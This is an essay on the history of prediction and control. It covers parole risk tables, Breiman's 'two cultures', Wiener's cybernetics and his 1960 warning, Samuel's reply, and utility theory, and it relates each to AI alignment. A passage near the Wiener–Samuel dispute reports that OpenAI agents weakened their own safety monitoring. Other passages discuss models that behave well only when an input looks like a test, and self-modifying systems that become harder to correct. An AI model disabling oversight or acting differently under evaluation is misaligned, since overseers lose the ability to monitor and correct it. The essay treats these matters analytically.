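The reformers who wanted to fit punishment to each offender around 1900 already relied on statistical claims about the causes of crime, so Harcourt rejects the simple story that statistics replaced an older concern for individuals. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (2026) goes further and traces risk assessment to a school of criminology that blamed crime on inherent defects in certain classes of people and favoured locking them up before they offended. This history is a reason to ask what a risk score is for, but it does not show whether the score is accurate. Hakeem and Ohlin tested accuracy by following parolees.

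### How prediction came before explanation

Some of the parole researchers still hoped to learn why people reoffend. Researchers in other fields gave up on finding such explanations and still did well. *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)* (Jones, 2018) tells this history from the 1940s onwards. Instrumentalists judge a model by how well it works as a tool and do not require it to describe the process behind the data.

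Jones begins with statisticians who thought their discipline had become too mathematical. Problems he worked on during the Second World War had led John Tukey, of Princeton and Bell Labs, to see statistics as something to use on data. In 1962 he called for a "data analysis" that would put usefulness before security and accept moderate errors. Much of this work took place outside statistics departments, in laboratories with military and intelligence funding. For example, engineers at the electronics company Philco worked for the US Army on recognising features in photographs. Their field was called pattern recognition, and by the late 1960s most of its researchers did not much care whether a neural network resembled a brain, as long as it classified things correctly.

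Funding explains who did the work, but the data also made the older approach difficult. A statistician who has a few variables can propose a law that generates the data and then estimate its terms. Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues in Moscow found that this approach failed when each case had hundreds of variables, so they looked instead for whatever function predicted best. Vapnik described this change as a move from realism to instrumentalism.

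The American statistician Leo Breiman reached a similar view through consulting, where he had tried to predict pollution in Los Angeles for the Environmental Protection Agency and to recognise ships for intelligence agencies. In 2001 he divided his profession into "two cultures". Statisticians in the first assume that a particular random process produced the data. To study pollution, they might write an equation in which smog depends on traffic, temperature and chance, then estimate its coefficients to find the effect of traffic. Those in the second treat the process as unknown and judge an algorithm by its errors on new cases. Breiman urged statisticians to join the second culture. His best-known contribution to it, the random forest, combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases through a series of questions. He admitted that such combinations were almost impossible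 to interpret, but they could be very accurate.

According to Jones, the success of these combined models made opaque models respectable, which helped neural networks return around 2012. This is plausible, but neural networks also gained followers because they predicted well, and the two causes are hard to separate. Jones also notes a prominent dissenter, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work on causality has become the standard answer to the idea that prediction is enough.

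*History Can Help Us Chart AI's Future*, Xiaochang Li's essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes the same change in speech recognition. In the 1970s, IBM researchers stopped trying to write down linguistic knowledge and instead used statistics to predict the most likely sequence of words. Their director, Fred Jelinek, compared this approach to an aeroplane, which flies without flapping its wings. The researchers had an unusually large amount of text to work with, about 100 million words, because IBM had paid keypunch operators to digitise over 100,000 pages of testimony during an antitrust case.

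Li uses this history to make two criticisms of data-driven models. They generalise from past examples, so they tend to repeat the faults in those examples, and they do not need to represent whatever produced the examples. She therefore finds it unsurprising that language models produce misinformation, since they estimate only how likely a piece of text is, not whether it is true.

The Illinois tables are good evidence for the first criticism, but they also show how to respond to it. A model goes out of date if the world changes, and people can update it if they keep collecting outcomes. Updating does not help if the records are skewed, as in the ratchet effect. The second criticism is right that the method does not require a model to represent its subject, but a model may do so anyway if that helps it predict. Jelinek's aeroplane is a useful comparison here too, because engineers did not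 copy the bird but still had to learn what keeps a wing in the air. Researchers can use tools that read a model's internal states to investigate whether it represents its subject in particular cases. Li's description fits a base model better than an assistant that has been through post-training.

### Why predicting is not steering

A model can predict perfectly well and still give bad advice about what to do. Suppose that 200 people are on parole, half of them at high risk and half at low risk, and that officials mostly supervise the high-risk group:

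| | Supervised | Not supervised |
|---|---|---|
| High risk | 90 people, 40% violate | 10 people, 80% violate |
| Low risk | 10 people, 5% violate | 90 people, 10% violate |
| Everyone | 100 people, 36.5% violate | 100 people, 17% violate |

Supervision halves the violation rate in each group, but in the bottom row alone, supervised people violate more than twice as often as the rest. If all you know about someone is that they are under supervision, you should indeed expect a higher risk. But the same figures would badly mislead officials who concluded that supervision causes violations. Abolishing it would raise the expected number of violations from 53.5 to 90, whereas supervising everyone would lower it to 45.

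The bottom row is misleading because officials chose whom to supervise based on risk, which also affects who violates. Statisticians call such a factor a confounder. To estimate the effect of supervision, the analyst has to compare people within each risk group and average the results, weighting each group by its size. With supervision, the expected violation rate is ½ × 40% + ½ × 5% = 22.5%. Without it, the rate is ½ × 80% + ½ × 10% = 45%.

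This calculation relies on the assumption that officials did not also choose whom to supervise on some other ground that affects violations, and the table cannot confirm this. For example, among the high-risk people, officials may have supervised those who had asked for help. If nobody recorded who had asked, adding more parolees to the data would make the misleading figures more precise without correcting them. Officials could avoid the assumption by choosing whom to supervise by lottery, because then the people in the two columns would not differ systematically.

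### Aligning models with what people do

The same problem can arise when engineers train an AI system on records of human behaviour. A helpline's staff might refer only the most distressed callers to a doctor. These callers would do worse on average than the others, even if the referrals helped them. A system that learned which responses tend to come before good outcomes might therefore learn to avoid referrals.

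Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, warn about errors of this kind. They describe alignment as changing a model's parameters θ with regard to a distance ‖f(θ) − g(ω)‖, where ω is the target and f and g put the model and the target into comparable form. They call alignment "empirical" if the target is observed human behaviour and "prescriptive" if it is a set of axioms chosen in advance. They object mainly to empirical alignment before a model is released, which includes RLHF. They argue that it builds the errors of the human data into the model, where engineers can no longer separate them from everything else it has learned.

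RLHF partly avoids the helpline problem because raters compare two answers to the same prompt, so differences between prompts cannot explain which answer wins. It is more vulnerable to the errors that survey statisticians study. The people who give ratings may differ from the people who will use the system. Some raters decline to answer, and others favour whichever option they saw first or last. Many of the choices may also depend on a personal characteristic of the raters that the developer doesn't know about. A larger sample reduces the chance error in sampling but none of these other problems, which counts against the hope of fixing alignment by collecting more ratings of the same kind.

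People also react to the systems that learn from them. RLHF treats preferences as fixed, but a person who has read many chatbot answers may come to judge new ones against those. The drivers in the profiling example also changed their behaviour in response to the searches. In both cases, acting on a prediction changed the population it described.

Rodemann and colleagues prefer prescriptive alignment because, they think, people are better at agreeing on rational principles than at following them. Their main example is transitivity, the principle that someone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Many people accept this principle and still make choices that violate it. One proposed method prevents such violations by skipping any question whose answer already follows from earlier ones. Suppose a person would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the first two questions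 compare A with B and then B with C, the person's answers imply that they prefer A to C. If the first two compare B with C and then C with A, the answers imply that they prefer B to A. Each result is consistent, but it depends on the order of the questions, and we can't use transitivity to determine which order reveals what the person wants.

Their experimental evidence has a similar weakness. They compared two ways of choosing words using the probabilities assigned by GPT2-XL, a language model from 2019. The first method scored higher on a measure of resemblance to human-written text, by 87.2 to 82.8. The second scored higher on a prescriptive measure that combines coherence with variety, by 89.7 to 82.2. When human judges compared the results, 66% found the second method's text more coherent and 59% found it more fluent. This shows well that imitating human writing and pleasing human readers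 are different goals. But it is a strange argument against relying on observed human behaviour, because the experiment itself relied on the judges' choices to decide which method was better.

Rodemann and colleagues also object that aligning a system with human beings limits what it can discover. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without any human games, became stronger than AlphaGo, which had started from them. In Go, however, the rules determine who has won. No such rule determines whether a chatbot is considerate, so a developer who wants it to be has to find out from people what they count as considerate. Rodemann and colleagues accept that imitation can be justified where performance is the main goal, and cite InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, whose developers reported that it performed better and cost less than larger models.

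### Testing by intervention

Burgess's table made many mistakes, but a board that rejected it would have gone back to two-minute interviews and psychiatrists who did worse at spotting failures. Similarly, in alignment, a reward model trained on biased ratings may still predict what users want better than a list of rules written by its developers. To show that developers should stop using the model, a critic has to identify something that works better or argue, as Harcourt did about profiling, that they should not attempt the task at all.

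Systems can also be tested by experiment, not only by how well they predict. The Swedish researchers randomly assigned women to be screened with or without the algorithm, so their result concerns what happens when a hospital uses it, not just whether it can recognise cancer in old images. Experiments are easier to run on language models than on patients. Engineers can train two copies of a model that differ in one respect, or give the same model a prompt many times with and without one detail changed, and compare the results. Such experiments measure causes directly, whatever the history of the methods that produced the model.

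Trials measure outcomes only in the conditions that the experimenters tried. A hospital in another country, with different machines and patients, needs some reason to expect the Swedish result to hold there, and the best reason would be an account of how the AI helped radiologists find the extra cancers. Members of Breiman's second culture can do without an explanation as long as new cases resemble the old ones. Developers who want to know how a model will behave in an untested situation have no outcomes to check, so they need to understand what produces the behaviour.

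## Purpose and feedback in cybernetics

Cybernetics grew out of an attempt to predict where aircraft would be. In September 1940, with German bombers over Britain, Norbert Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who was in charge of American war research, to offer his help. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003) describes his next project, a predictor for anti-aircraft guns. If a shell takes 20 seconds to reach the height of an aircraft flying at 100 metres per second, the gunner has to aim two kilometres ahead, and the pilot may turn before the shell gets there. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow wanted a machine that would estimate the aircraft's future position from tracking data.

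Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, records that the project "was not a success". However, it led Wiener to the general idea that purposeful behaviour consists in reducing the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one. For the gunner, this is the gap between the target and the exploding shells. Engineers had built devices that reduce such gaps since the governors of nineteenth-century steam engines, but describing animals and people in the same way was new.

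### Purpose defined by feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) proposed studying an object only through its input (outside events that change it) and its output (changes it makes in its surroundings), not its internal structure. It counted behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed at a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches some relation to something else. A torpedo that steers towards its target is purposeful in this sense. A clock is designed for a purpose, but its behaviour is not purposeful because its hands do not move towards any final condition.

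They then explained purpose through negative feedback, in which an object's distance from its goal controls what it does next. Signals from the goal hold back movements that would otherwise go too far. A snake striking at a frog gets no such signals during the strike, which is too quick for its eyes to correct. A cat chasing a mouse does get them, and it also predicts, since it runs towards where the mouse is about to be. The paper is not quite consistent, because it lists the snake's strike as purposeful behaviour without feedback but also states that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback. Perhaps they meant that the snake needed a signal from the frog before it struck.

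Their definition answered an old objection to teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes. Scientists distrusted it because it seemed to make a future event cause a present one. In a feedback system, the present error causes the correction. The torpedo turns because of the signal that reaches it now, whether or not it ever hits the ship.

The definition has trouble with purposes whose object is missing. Someone who searches the house for keys that a thief has taken is acting on purpose, but no signal from the keys guides the search. The definition also cannot distinguish between two systems that behave alike for different reasons. An honest cashier and one who is honest only in front of a camera behave the same while the camera is on. AI evaluators have the same problem with a model that may behave well only when its input looks like a test. Rosenblueth and colleagues knew that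 their method left out internal organisation, and wrote that studying it would reveal "deep differences" between machines and organisms.

This 1943 paper is a reasonable starting point for a historian asking why AI researchers came to infer a system's goals from its behaviour in tests. But the resemblance alone does not show that today's evaluators got the habit from cybernetics, because behaviourist psychologists had already spent decades studying animals through their outward behaviour.

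### Corrections that settle and corrections that grow

A small calculation shows when feedback works. Suppose that a gunner's aim is off by an error *e*, and that after each shot the gunner shifts the aim by *k* times the error. The remaining error is *e* − *ke*, or (1 − *k*)*e*, so each step multiplies the error by (1 − *k*). With an initial error of 100 metres:

| Step | k = 0.5 | k = 1.5 | k = 2.5 |
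|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | −50 | −150 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 225 |
| 3 | 12.5 | −12.5 | −337.5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 6.25 | 506.25 |

A minus sign means the aim is off on the other side. The error shrinks when *k* is between 0 and 2. If *k* is 1, the error disappears in one step, and if *k* is 2, it swings between 100 and −100 forever. Above 2, every correction makes the error larger, even though each one goes in the right direction.

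The 1943 paper describes the last case without the algebra. A machine chases a moving light, overshoots, gets an even stronger signal to turn back, and overshoots further the other way. Rosenblueth and colleagues compared it with patients who have damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. Such patients may seem normal at rest, but when they lift a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. Rosenblueth and colleagues suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in such movements.

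Late information can do as much damage as an excessive correction. Suppose *k* is 1, but the gunner always corrects for the error one step earlier. The errors then run 100, 100, 0, −100, −100, 0, 100, and keep repeating. The same correction would have removed the error at once if the gunner had used the latest measurement.

A feedback loop reduces the distance to whatever target somebody has set. The calculation does not determine whether the gunner is aiming at the right aircraft. Wiener's later warning about machines combines this limit with the problem of delay.

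### How many responses a regulator needs

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, another founder of cybernetics, studied how many different responses a regulator needs. A regulator is anything that acts to keep a result steady despite disturbances. Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a minimum for the number of different results that will still occur, given the number of disturbances and the number of responses available.

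Imagine six possible disturbances and a regulator with two responses, A and B. The table gives the outcome of each combination, using the letters *a* to *f*:

| Disturbance | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d |
| 2 | b | e |
| 3 | c | f |
| 4 | d | a |
| 5 | e | b |
| 6 | f | c |

The regulator does best by responding to disturbances 1 to 3 with A and 4 to 6 with B, which leaves three outcomes, *a*, *b* and *c*. No table of this kind allows fewer, because no letter appears twice in a column and each response can therefore produce a given outcome for only one disturbance. Two responses can bring at most two disturbances to the same outcome, so six disturbances need at least three outcomes. In logarithms, the variety of the disturbances is log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits. The responses remove at most log₂ 2, or 1 bit, which leaves at least log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits.

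The result requires that the same response to two different disturbances give two different outcomes. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an online explanation of the principle, states this condition and adds a term for buffering, which reduces variety without an active response. A roof, for example, keeps out rain, hail and snow without distinguishing between them.

Under Ashby's law, people may still be able to control an AI system that can do more things than they can. Switching it off is a single response that may bring thousands of different faults to the same outcome, a machine that does nothing. The law becomes a serious obstacle if stopping is unacceptable, as it might be with a system that runs a hospital's ventilators, because the overseers then need a suitable response to each fault.

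*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) states the law without the condition. It applies the law to AI agents, which are language models that use tools over many steps, and concludes that an agent needs at least as much variety in its outputs and internal states as its environment has. This requirement is too strong. An agent that books a train ticket can ignore most of what appears on the railway's website because it does not affect the booking.

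### Wiener's warning in *Science*

Wiener gave a lecture on the dangers of automation in December 1959 and published it the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He began by rejecting the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He thought this belief was dangerous because it led people to think they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

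Wiener's main evidence was a program that played checkers. The simplest game-playing machines give fixed numerical weights to features such as the value of the pieces and their mobility, and choose the move with the highest total. A learning machine also reviews past games and works out which weights would have correlated best with winning. He reported that after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, such machines could clearly beat the person who had programmed them. They were still clumsy in the endgame because they used the same strategy throughout. He nevertheless concluded that they were no longer completely under their makers' control, since the programmer had set neither their tactics nor the detailed weights.

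Wiener allowed that people might in principle eventually understand any machine they built, but perhaps only long after it had finished its task. This is the delayed gunner's problem again, with a person as the slow part of the loop. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall, however good the brakes are. Wiener compared this with locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which patients' muscles work but they fall because they cannot sense the position of their bodies. Similarly, people may have a working off switch and not know when to use it.

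The last part of the argument is about goals. In stories about magic, wishes tend to be granted literally. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200, and his son's employer sends him that sum to console him for the son's death at work. Wiener's real counterpart was a bottle factory. If its program aims at maximum output, the owner may go bankrupt from unsaleable stock before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

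Norbert Wiener thought machines might one day decide when to fire nuclear weapons. He saw that nobody could train them on real wars, since enough experience "would probably see humanity already wiped out", so their designers would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might get a winning score while destroying the country. Today's developers have a similar difficulty with catastrophic behaviour, which they can only test for in simulations.

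Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere effectively with a machine after starting it, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". The danger therefore arises only when the goal is wrong and people fail to intervene. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 bottles a day and can sell 6,000. An owner who checks after a week finds 28,000 surplus bottles, while one who checks after 180 days finds 720,000. The program's goal is equally wrong in both cases. Engineers can reduce the risk by improving the goal or by making intervention faster and better informed. These two approaches roughly correspond to alignment and to control in its narrow sense.

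Wiener was less careful when he compared machines to slaves. He wrote that owners wanted slaves to be intelligent and obedient, but that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". The comparison assumes that an intelligent machine would have interests of its own, as a slave does. The bottle factory example is a better basis for the warning because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

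### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, he argued, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". Any intentions the machine seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by the programmer's rules.

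Samuel's point that machines have no will is a weaker reply to Wiener than it seems, because Wiener's bottle factory has no will either. Its owner asked for as many bottles as possible and got them. Samuel's idea of subsidiary intentions even helps to explain the danger. A program given the goal of maximum output may follow rules that somebody wrote and derive the further goal of buying up all the available glass, even if nobody wanted that result. Samuel was right, though, that talk of genies can hide the people responsible when a factory floods its warehouse, including whoever chose the goal and whoever failed to check on the factory.

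The phrase about what people put in has two meanings. It may mean that everything a machine does results from its program, its data and the laws of physics. This is true, or close enough, but a machine can still surprise its makers. It may instead mean that a machine cannot produce anything its makers did not already know, and Samuel's own work counts against that. The abstract of his checkers paper reports that in 8 or 10 hours his program learned to play better than he did. He had given it the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features that might matter, but had not specified how much each one mattered or even whether it was good or bad.

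Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In March 1981, he sent the mathematician P. R. Masani drafts about an earlier essay of Wiener's, in which he described Wiener's 1960 article as showing an "almost paranoid obsession" with automation. Samuel (1981) had also noticed that Wiener, in the early 1950s, expected computers to remain poor at handling information, which became their main use. He thought that Wiener would have worried even more had he foreseen this, but that the fears had turned out to be largely unjustified. That was a reasonable summary of twenty years in which people mostly had time to correct their computers, but it did not show what would happen when they had less time.

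### The dispute in 2026

A recent result in computer science is a good test of Samuel's claim. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether a set of variables, each either true or false, can meet a list of conditions that each involve three of the variables. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ possible assignments. Computer scientists knew faster methods than trying them all, but the worst-case time for these methods still grew exponentially. The exponential time hypothesis held that this was unavoidable, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*.

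Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refutes it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than the number of variables. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The paper's result also has a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

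The algorithm came from what people put in only in the causal sense that they had built and trained the model. Nobody had put in the algorithm itself, and many experts had assumed that none existed, so Samuel's claim fails in the sense he needed against Wiener. Another mathematical result from Anthropic fits Samuel's picture of intentions better. The company describes how Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about prime numbers. The model tried 650 ideas without success. After a second prompt, it coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half and found a new lower bound. Sumner supplied the aim, and the model derived the subsidiary aims by working out what to try. This was most of the work, so it is not very reassuring that the aims the model derived were only subsidiary.

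The 3-SAT result supports Wiener's claims about the originality of machines and the delay in human understanding. The site that published the paper labels the text as mainly AI-generated and lists human understanding of it as "some parts". The result does not support his warning of disaster, which applies to machines that act. A proof does nothing while people are reading it, and a computer can check it before anybody understands it.

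OpenAI reported a case of that kind in October. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), its agents interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring. This fits Wiener's general point that a joint enterprise goes wrong if the partners have not fully communicated its purpose. It differs from his fables, where wishes are granted literally, because the agents read more into their instructions than the words contained. Samuel could attribute the behaviour to instructions and training, but not to the intentions of the people who gave the instructions.

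### Whether Wiener founded alignment

People sometimes treat Wiener as the founder of the alignment field because his sentence about the purpose put into the machine is so close to a modern statement of the alignment problem. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* asserts that his concerns have "no doubt influenced" his successors, but it gives no evidence of how. It also describes a 1949 essay for the *New York Times* in which Wiener had already warned that machines would do what we ask rather than what we ought to ask. The editor rejected the essay, but a draft survived in an archive. The draft is good evidence of what Wiener thought, but it could hardly have influenced anyone at the time because it was unpublished.

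Some of Wiener's work did reach later researchers. The mathematics of feedback passed into control engineering, which strongly influenced reinforcement learning. His 1960 warning is now well known in the field, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, quotes it in *Human Compatible* (2019). But a quotation does not show where an idea came from, because a researcher can reach a conclusion independently and then quote a predecessor.

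aelkus, in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem*, suggests that rediscovery is the usual pattern. On this account, each generation since the 1940s has found Wiener's problem again and proposed much the same remedies: understand better what we are telling the machine, predict what could go wrong, and limit the damage. Wiener himself offered no systematic method. The problem may recur because anyone who gives orders to a powerful machine will run into it sooner or later. Wiener did not claim to be the first, either. He credited the nineteenth-century writer Samuel Butler with foreseeing that machines might come to dominate people, and took his account of literal wishes from folk tales.

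Wiener is therefore best described as someone who formulated the alignment problem early. Founding a research field also requires methods and people to continue them, and there is little sign that he provided either for alignment.

One reason for the gap is that John McCarthy, who chose the term "artificial intelligence" for the 1956 Dartmouth meeting, wanted some distance from Norbert Wiener. He later recalled that he chose the name partly to escape association with cybernetics, whose emphasis on analogue feedback he thought mistaken, and to avoid having either to accept Wiener as a guru or to argue with him. The new name also suited a different kind of work. Pickering explains that the symbolic AI of the 1950s modelled a brain that thinks, while cybernetics had pictured a brain that acts on the world through feedback. To get a robot through a door, a symbolic programmer would have it reason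 out a plan from a description of the room, while a cybernetician would have it move, measure how far off it was, and correct itself.

*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a more continuous history, in which AI emerged at Dartmouth on the foundation of cybernetics. This account also has some support, since Samuel took part at Dartmouth and his program adjusted its weights according to results. The name "artificial intelligence" separated the two communities more sharply than it separated their techniques. Still, a historian who draws an unbroken line from Wiener to alignment has to explain how his ideas persisted through a period when leading AI researchers were trying to avoid him.

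### The wartime opponent

The historian Peter Galison argues that cybernetics took its picture of human beings from the enemy pilot whom Wiener's predictor was meant to help shoot down. This pilot was skilled and so closely joined to his aircraft that the two could count as one machine. Galison's 1994 article, also called *The Ontology of the Enemy*, contrasts him with two other enemies of the Second World War, the racial caricature of the Japanese soldier and the anonymous people beneath a bomber.

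*Precognitive Systems* quotes Galison's description of how the model of an inaccessible enemy's mind grew to include the Allied gunner, who was also correcting errors, and then the feedback systems of the human body in general. Galison argues that we came to understand ourselves through our picture of the enemy, instead of imagining the enemy as a version of ourselves.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) is good evidence for part of the claim that cybernetics grew out of wartime work. It discusses a torpedo alongside a machine that chases a light and a patient lifting a glass of water. But the patient did not come from air defence; Rosenblueth had his own interest in physiology, and Wiener dedicated *Cybernetics* (1948) to him as "for many years my companion in science". Thermostats and governors were another peaceful source of ideas about feedback. The war probably explains the timing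 of Wiener's work on feedback better than it explains every use he made of the idea.

In his 1960 article, Wiener criticised the theory of games, developed by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, for assuming a perfect opponent. In Wiener's view, Nelson won at sea because he judged from past battles how inexperienced his actual opponents were. A chess player may likewise study a particular opponent's habits. This supports Galison in one respect, since it still treats another person as a pattern to predict. But an opponent predicted from past behaviour, unlike an unstoppable enemy, can be weak and make mistakes.

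Galison does not say that feedback commits anyone to this view of people, and he warns that it would be "erroneous" to see cybernetics as a "logically impelled set of beliefs". His history is therefore a reason to look for the wartime picture in present systems, and it fits some better than others. The people who compare answers for RLHF are not opponents, and engineers want to learn from them. Researchers who design monitors for AI agents, by contrast, often assume that the agent is trying to evade the monitor. They have a good reason unrelated to anti-aircraft research, since a monitor that can catch a determined opponent should also catch many careless mistakes. The assumption would become harmful if they began to treat it as a finding about the system rather than a premise of the test.

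### A catch-all ancestor

Critics can find cybernetics behind almost anything, partly because its founders wanted it to apply that widely. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch chaired the Macy conferences, where the group met between 1946 and 1953. He recalled that the meetings began because Wiener and his friends had shown that feedback applied to all goal-directed activity "from steam engines to human societies". If thermostats, cats, markets and training runs are all feedback systems, then calling alignment cybernetic gives very little information about it. McCulloch also reported that the group's consensus was "never unanimous", so critics who blame a single cybernetic worldview for later developments need to say whose they mean.

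A claim of descent from cybernetics is useful only if it identifies a feature that many other feedback systems lack. Galison's claim does this because it concerns a specific model of the pilot, and so does a claim based on the 1943 method of defining purpose by outward behaviour. The observation that engineers measure results and make corrections is too general, because people in unrelated trades, such as bakers, do the same.

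Even a well-documented origin may reveal little about a technology's effects, which have to be measured directly. aelkus illustrates this with the story that Robert Moses, the planner of New York's parkways, had their bridges built low to keep buses full of poorer people away from the beaches. Moses's prejudices are not in doubt, but aelkus notes that later research discredited the story, which critics had accepted because it explained the effect neatly. Following the political theorist Langdon Winner, aelkus argues that a technology's social origins have no necessary connection with its consequences. For example, the military paid for early computers, but hippies later adopted them.

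### The return of cybernetics in 2026

Several recent papers use this history for opposite purposes, some to recommend cybernetics and others to move beyond it. Nosrati and colleagues describe RLHF as a control loop in which the language model is the system, human feedback is the signal and reinforcement learning is the controller. This is a helpful first sketch, but the signal in the last stage usually comes from the reward model, which is only a proxy for the goal. RLHF also differs from a thermostat, which stops heating when the room is warm enough. A reward has no such set point, because another answer might always score higher. The calculation with *k* therefore cannot show whether RLHF will settle on good behaviour.

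Wang, Yang and colleagues want a new science of "agent cybernetics". They complain that engineers assemble AI agents by trial and error, and they match six laws of classical cybernetics with six principles for designing agents. The feedback principle, for example, applies to agents that repeat an old plan after a tool has reported an error. The researchers recommend requiring the agent to acknowledge each result before it plans the next step. Agents may also drift from their task as messages pile up, so the researchers propose a fast loop that keeps reminding the agent of its original task and a slow loop that revises the goal or asks a person if the reminders keep failing.

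These proposals are sensible, and the old vocabulary makes it easier to see what they have in common. But engineers had found tool loops, reminders and reflection steps useful before anyone derived them from Ashby or Wiener. Wang, Yang and colleagues cite the success of harnesses, the software that runs an agent and feeds results back to it, as evidence that closing the loop matters. This explains a success that was already known. Correctly predicting which of two untried designs will fail would be stronger evidence for the theory.

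The most promising candidate is the law about information, under which a regulator fails if corrections cannot reach it fast enough, however good its policy is. If agents take 10,000 actions an hour and a person can review 100, then 99% go ahead without review, and these may include important ones unless something selects those for review. Engineers can measure this gap before choosing a design, which puts a number on Wiener's worry about speed. The slow loop raises his other worry, because an agent that can revise its own goal may revise it wrongly. Engineers can use cybernetics to describe such a loop, but not to decide who should have final authority over it.

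Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) write in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* that the dominant approach to AI safety descends from Wiener's control theory, which they describe as minimising the difference between a system's output and a reference signal. They say this became the practice of training a model until its observable behaviour matches what people approve of, and then testing that behaviour. They think this practice is adequate for a fixed model, but not for one that can change how it learns.

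A system that modifies itself might go on behaving well while becoming harder to correct. Suppose each correction halves a gunner's error, so that an error of 100 falls to about 3 after five corrections. If the system changed itself so that each correction removed only 5%, five corrections would reduce an error of 100 only to about 77. Nobody would notice the change while the error was zero, because there would be nothing to correct. Wang, Dorchen and Jin therefore want developers to test for "teachability", the ability to keep learning from human correction after a system has modified itself. They propose measuring how much a batch of corrections still changes the system, and reserving part of the system's capacity for future corrections.

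Their evidence is weaker than their argument. They offer a small synthetic study and do not claim to have validated their list of failures on deployed systems. They also cite research showing that neural networks can lose the ability to learn from new data, which makes the concern plausible even for systems that do not modify themselves.

The history that Wang, Dorchen and Jin give is unfair to Wiener. Its description fits the 1943 definition of purpose, which left out internal structure. But by 1960 Wiener was writing about machines whose policy "itself improves with learning", and about people who could no longer understand or correct them in time. He had seen much of the problem that this history presents as a departure from his tradition. Their proposal does not need the history, because developers can find out whether a system still responds to correction by correcting it and measuring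 what changes.

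## Rational decision as optimisation

A feedback loop can bring a gun's aim closer to a target, but somebody has to choose the target. In the 1940s, mathematicians and economists worked out a general method for making choices. The decision-maker scores every possible outcome by how good it is, calculates the average score each action would produce, and takes the action with the highest average. The scores came from economics, and the method of averaging them came from statistics. Computers, which arrived in the same decade, could compare far more options than a person working by hand. Many researchers came to regard this method as the definition of a rational choice.

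### The utility theorem

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, whose theory of games Wiener criticised, asked when a person's choices between risky options fit a single scale of value. They proved their answer in the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. It concerns lotteries, which give each of several outcomes with a known probability. In the form that textbooks now use, the theorem has four axioms:

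1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if they like A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, they like A at least as much as C.
3. Continuity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, there is some probability *p* at which they are indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise.
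4. Independence: if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a chance of A to the same chance of B when both lotteries otherwise give the same thing, C.

A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function *u* such that they always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + …, where each *x* is an outcome and each *p* is its probability.

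Suppose someone likes a seaside holiday best, a city holiday second and staying at home least. We can assign the seaside a utility of 1 and home a utility of 0. If the person is indifferent between the city and an 80% chance of the seaside (with home otherwise), the city has a utility of 0.8. We can then predict that they would choose the city over a coin toss between the seaside and home, which has an expected utility of 0.5. Utilities of 107 for the seaside, 87 for the city and 7 for home would give the same predictions, because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

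The theorem therefore lets an adviser use a person's answers about simple gambles to work out what that person would choose in complicated ones if they were consistent. It places no limit on what the person may want, so someone who prefers illness to health can satisfy every axiom.

The theorem also does not show that real people are consistent. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais asked people to choose between a guaranteed one million and a lottery with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. He also asked them to choose between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million. Many people choose the guaranteed million in the first case and the chance of five million in the second. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that 0.11 × u(1 million) is greater than 0.10 × u(5 million), and the second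 implies the opposite. Theorists still disagree about whether these people are making a mistake or the independence axiom is too strict.

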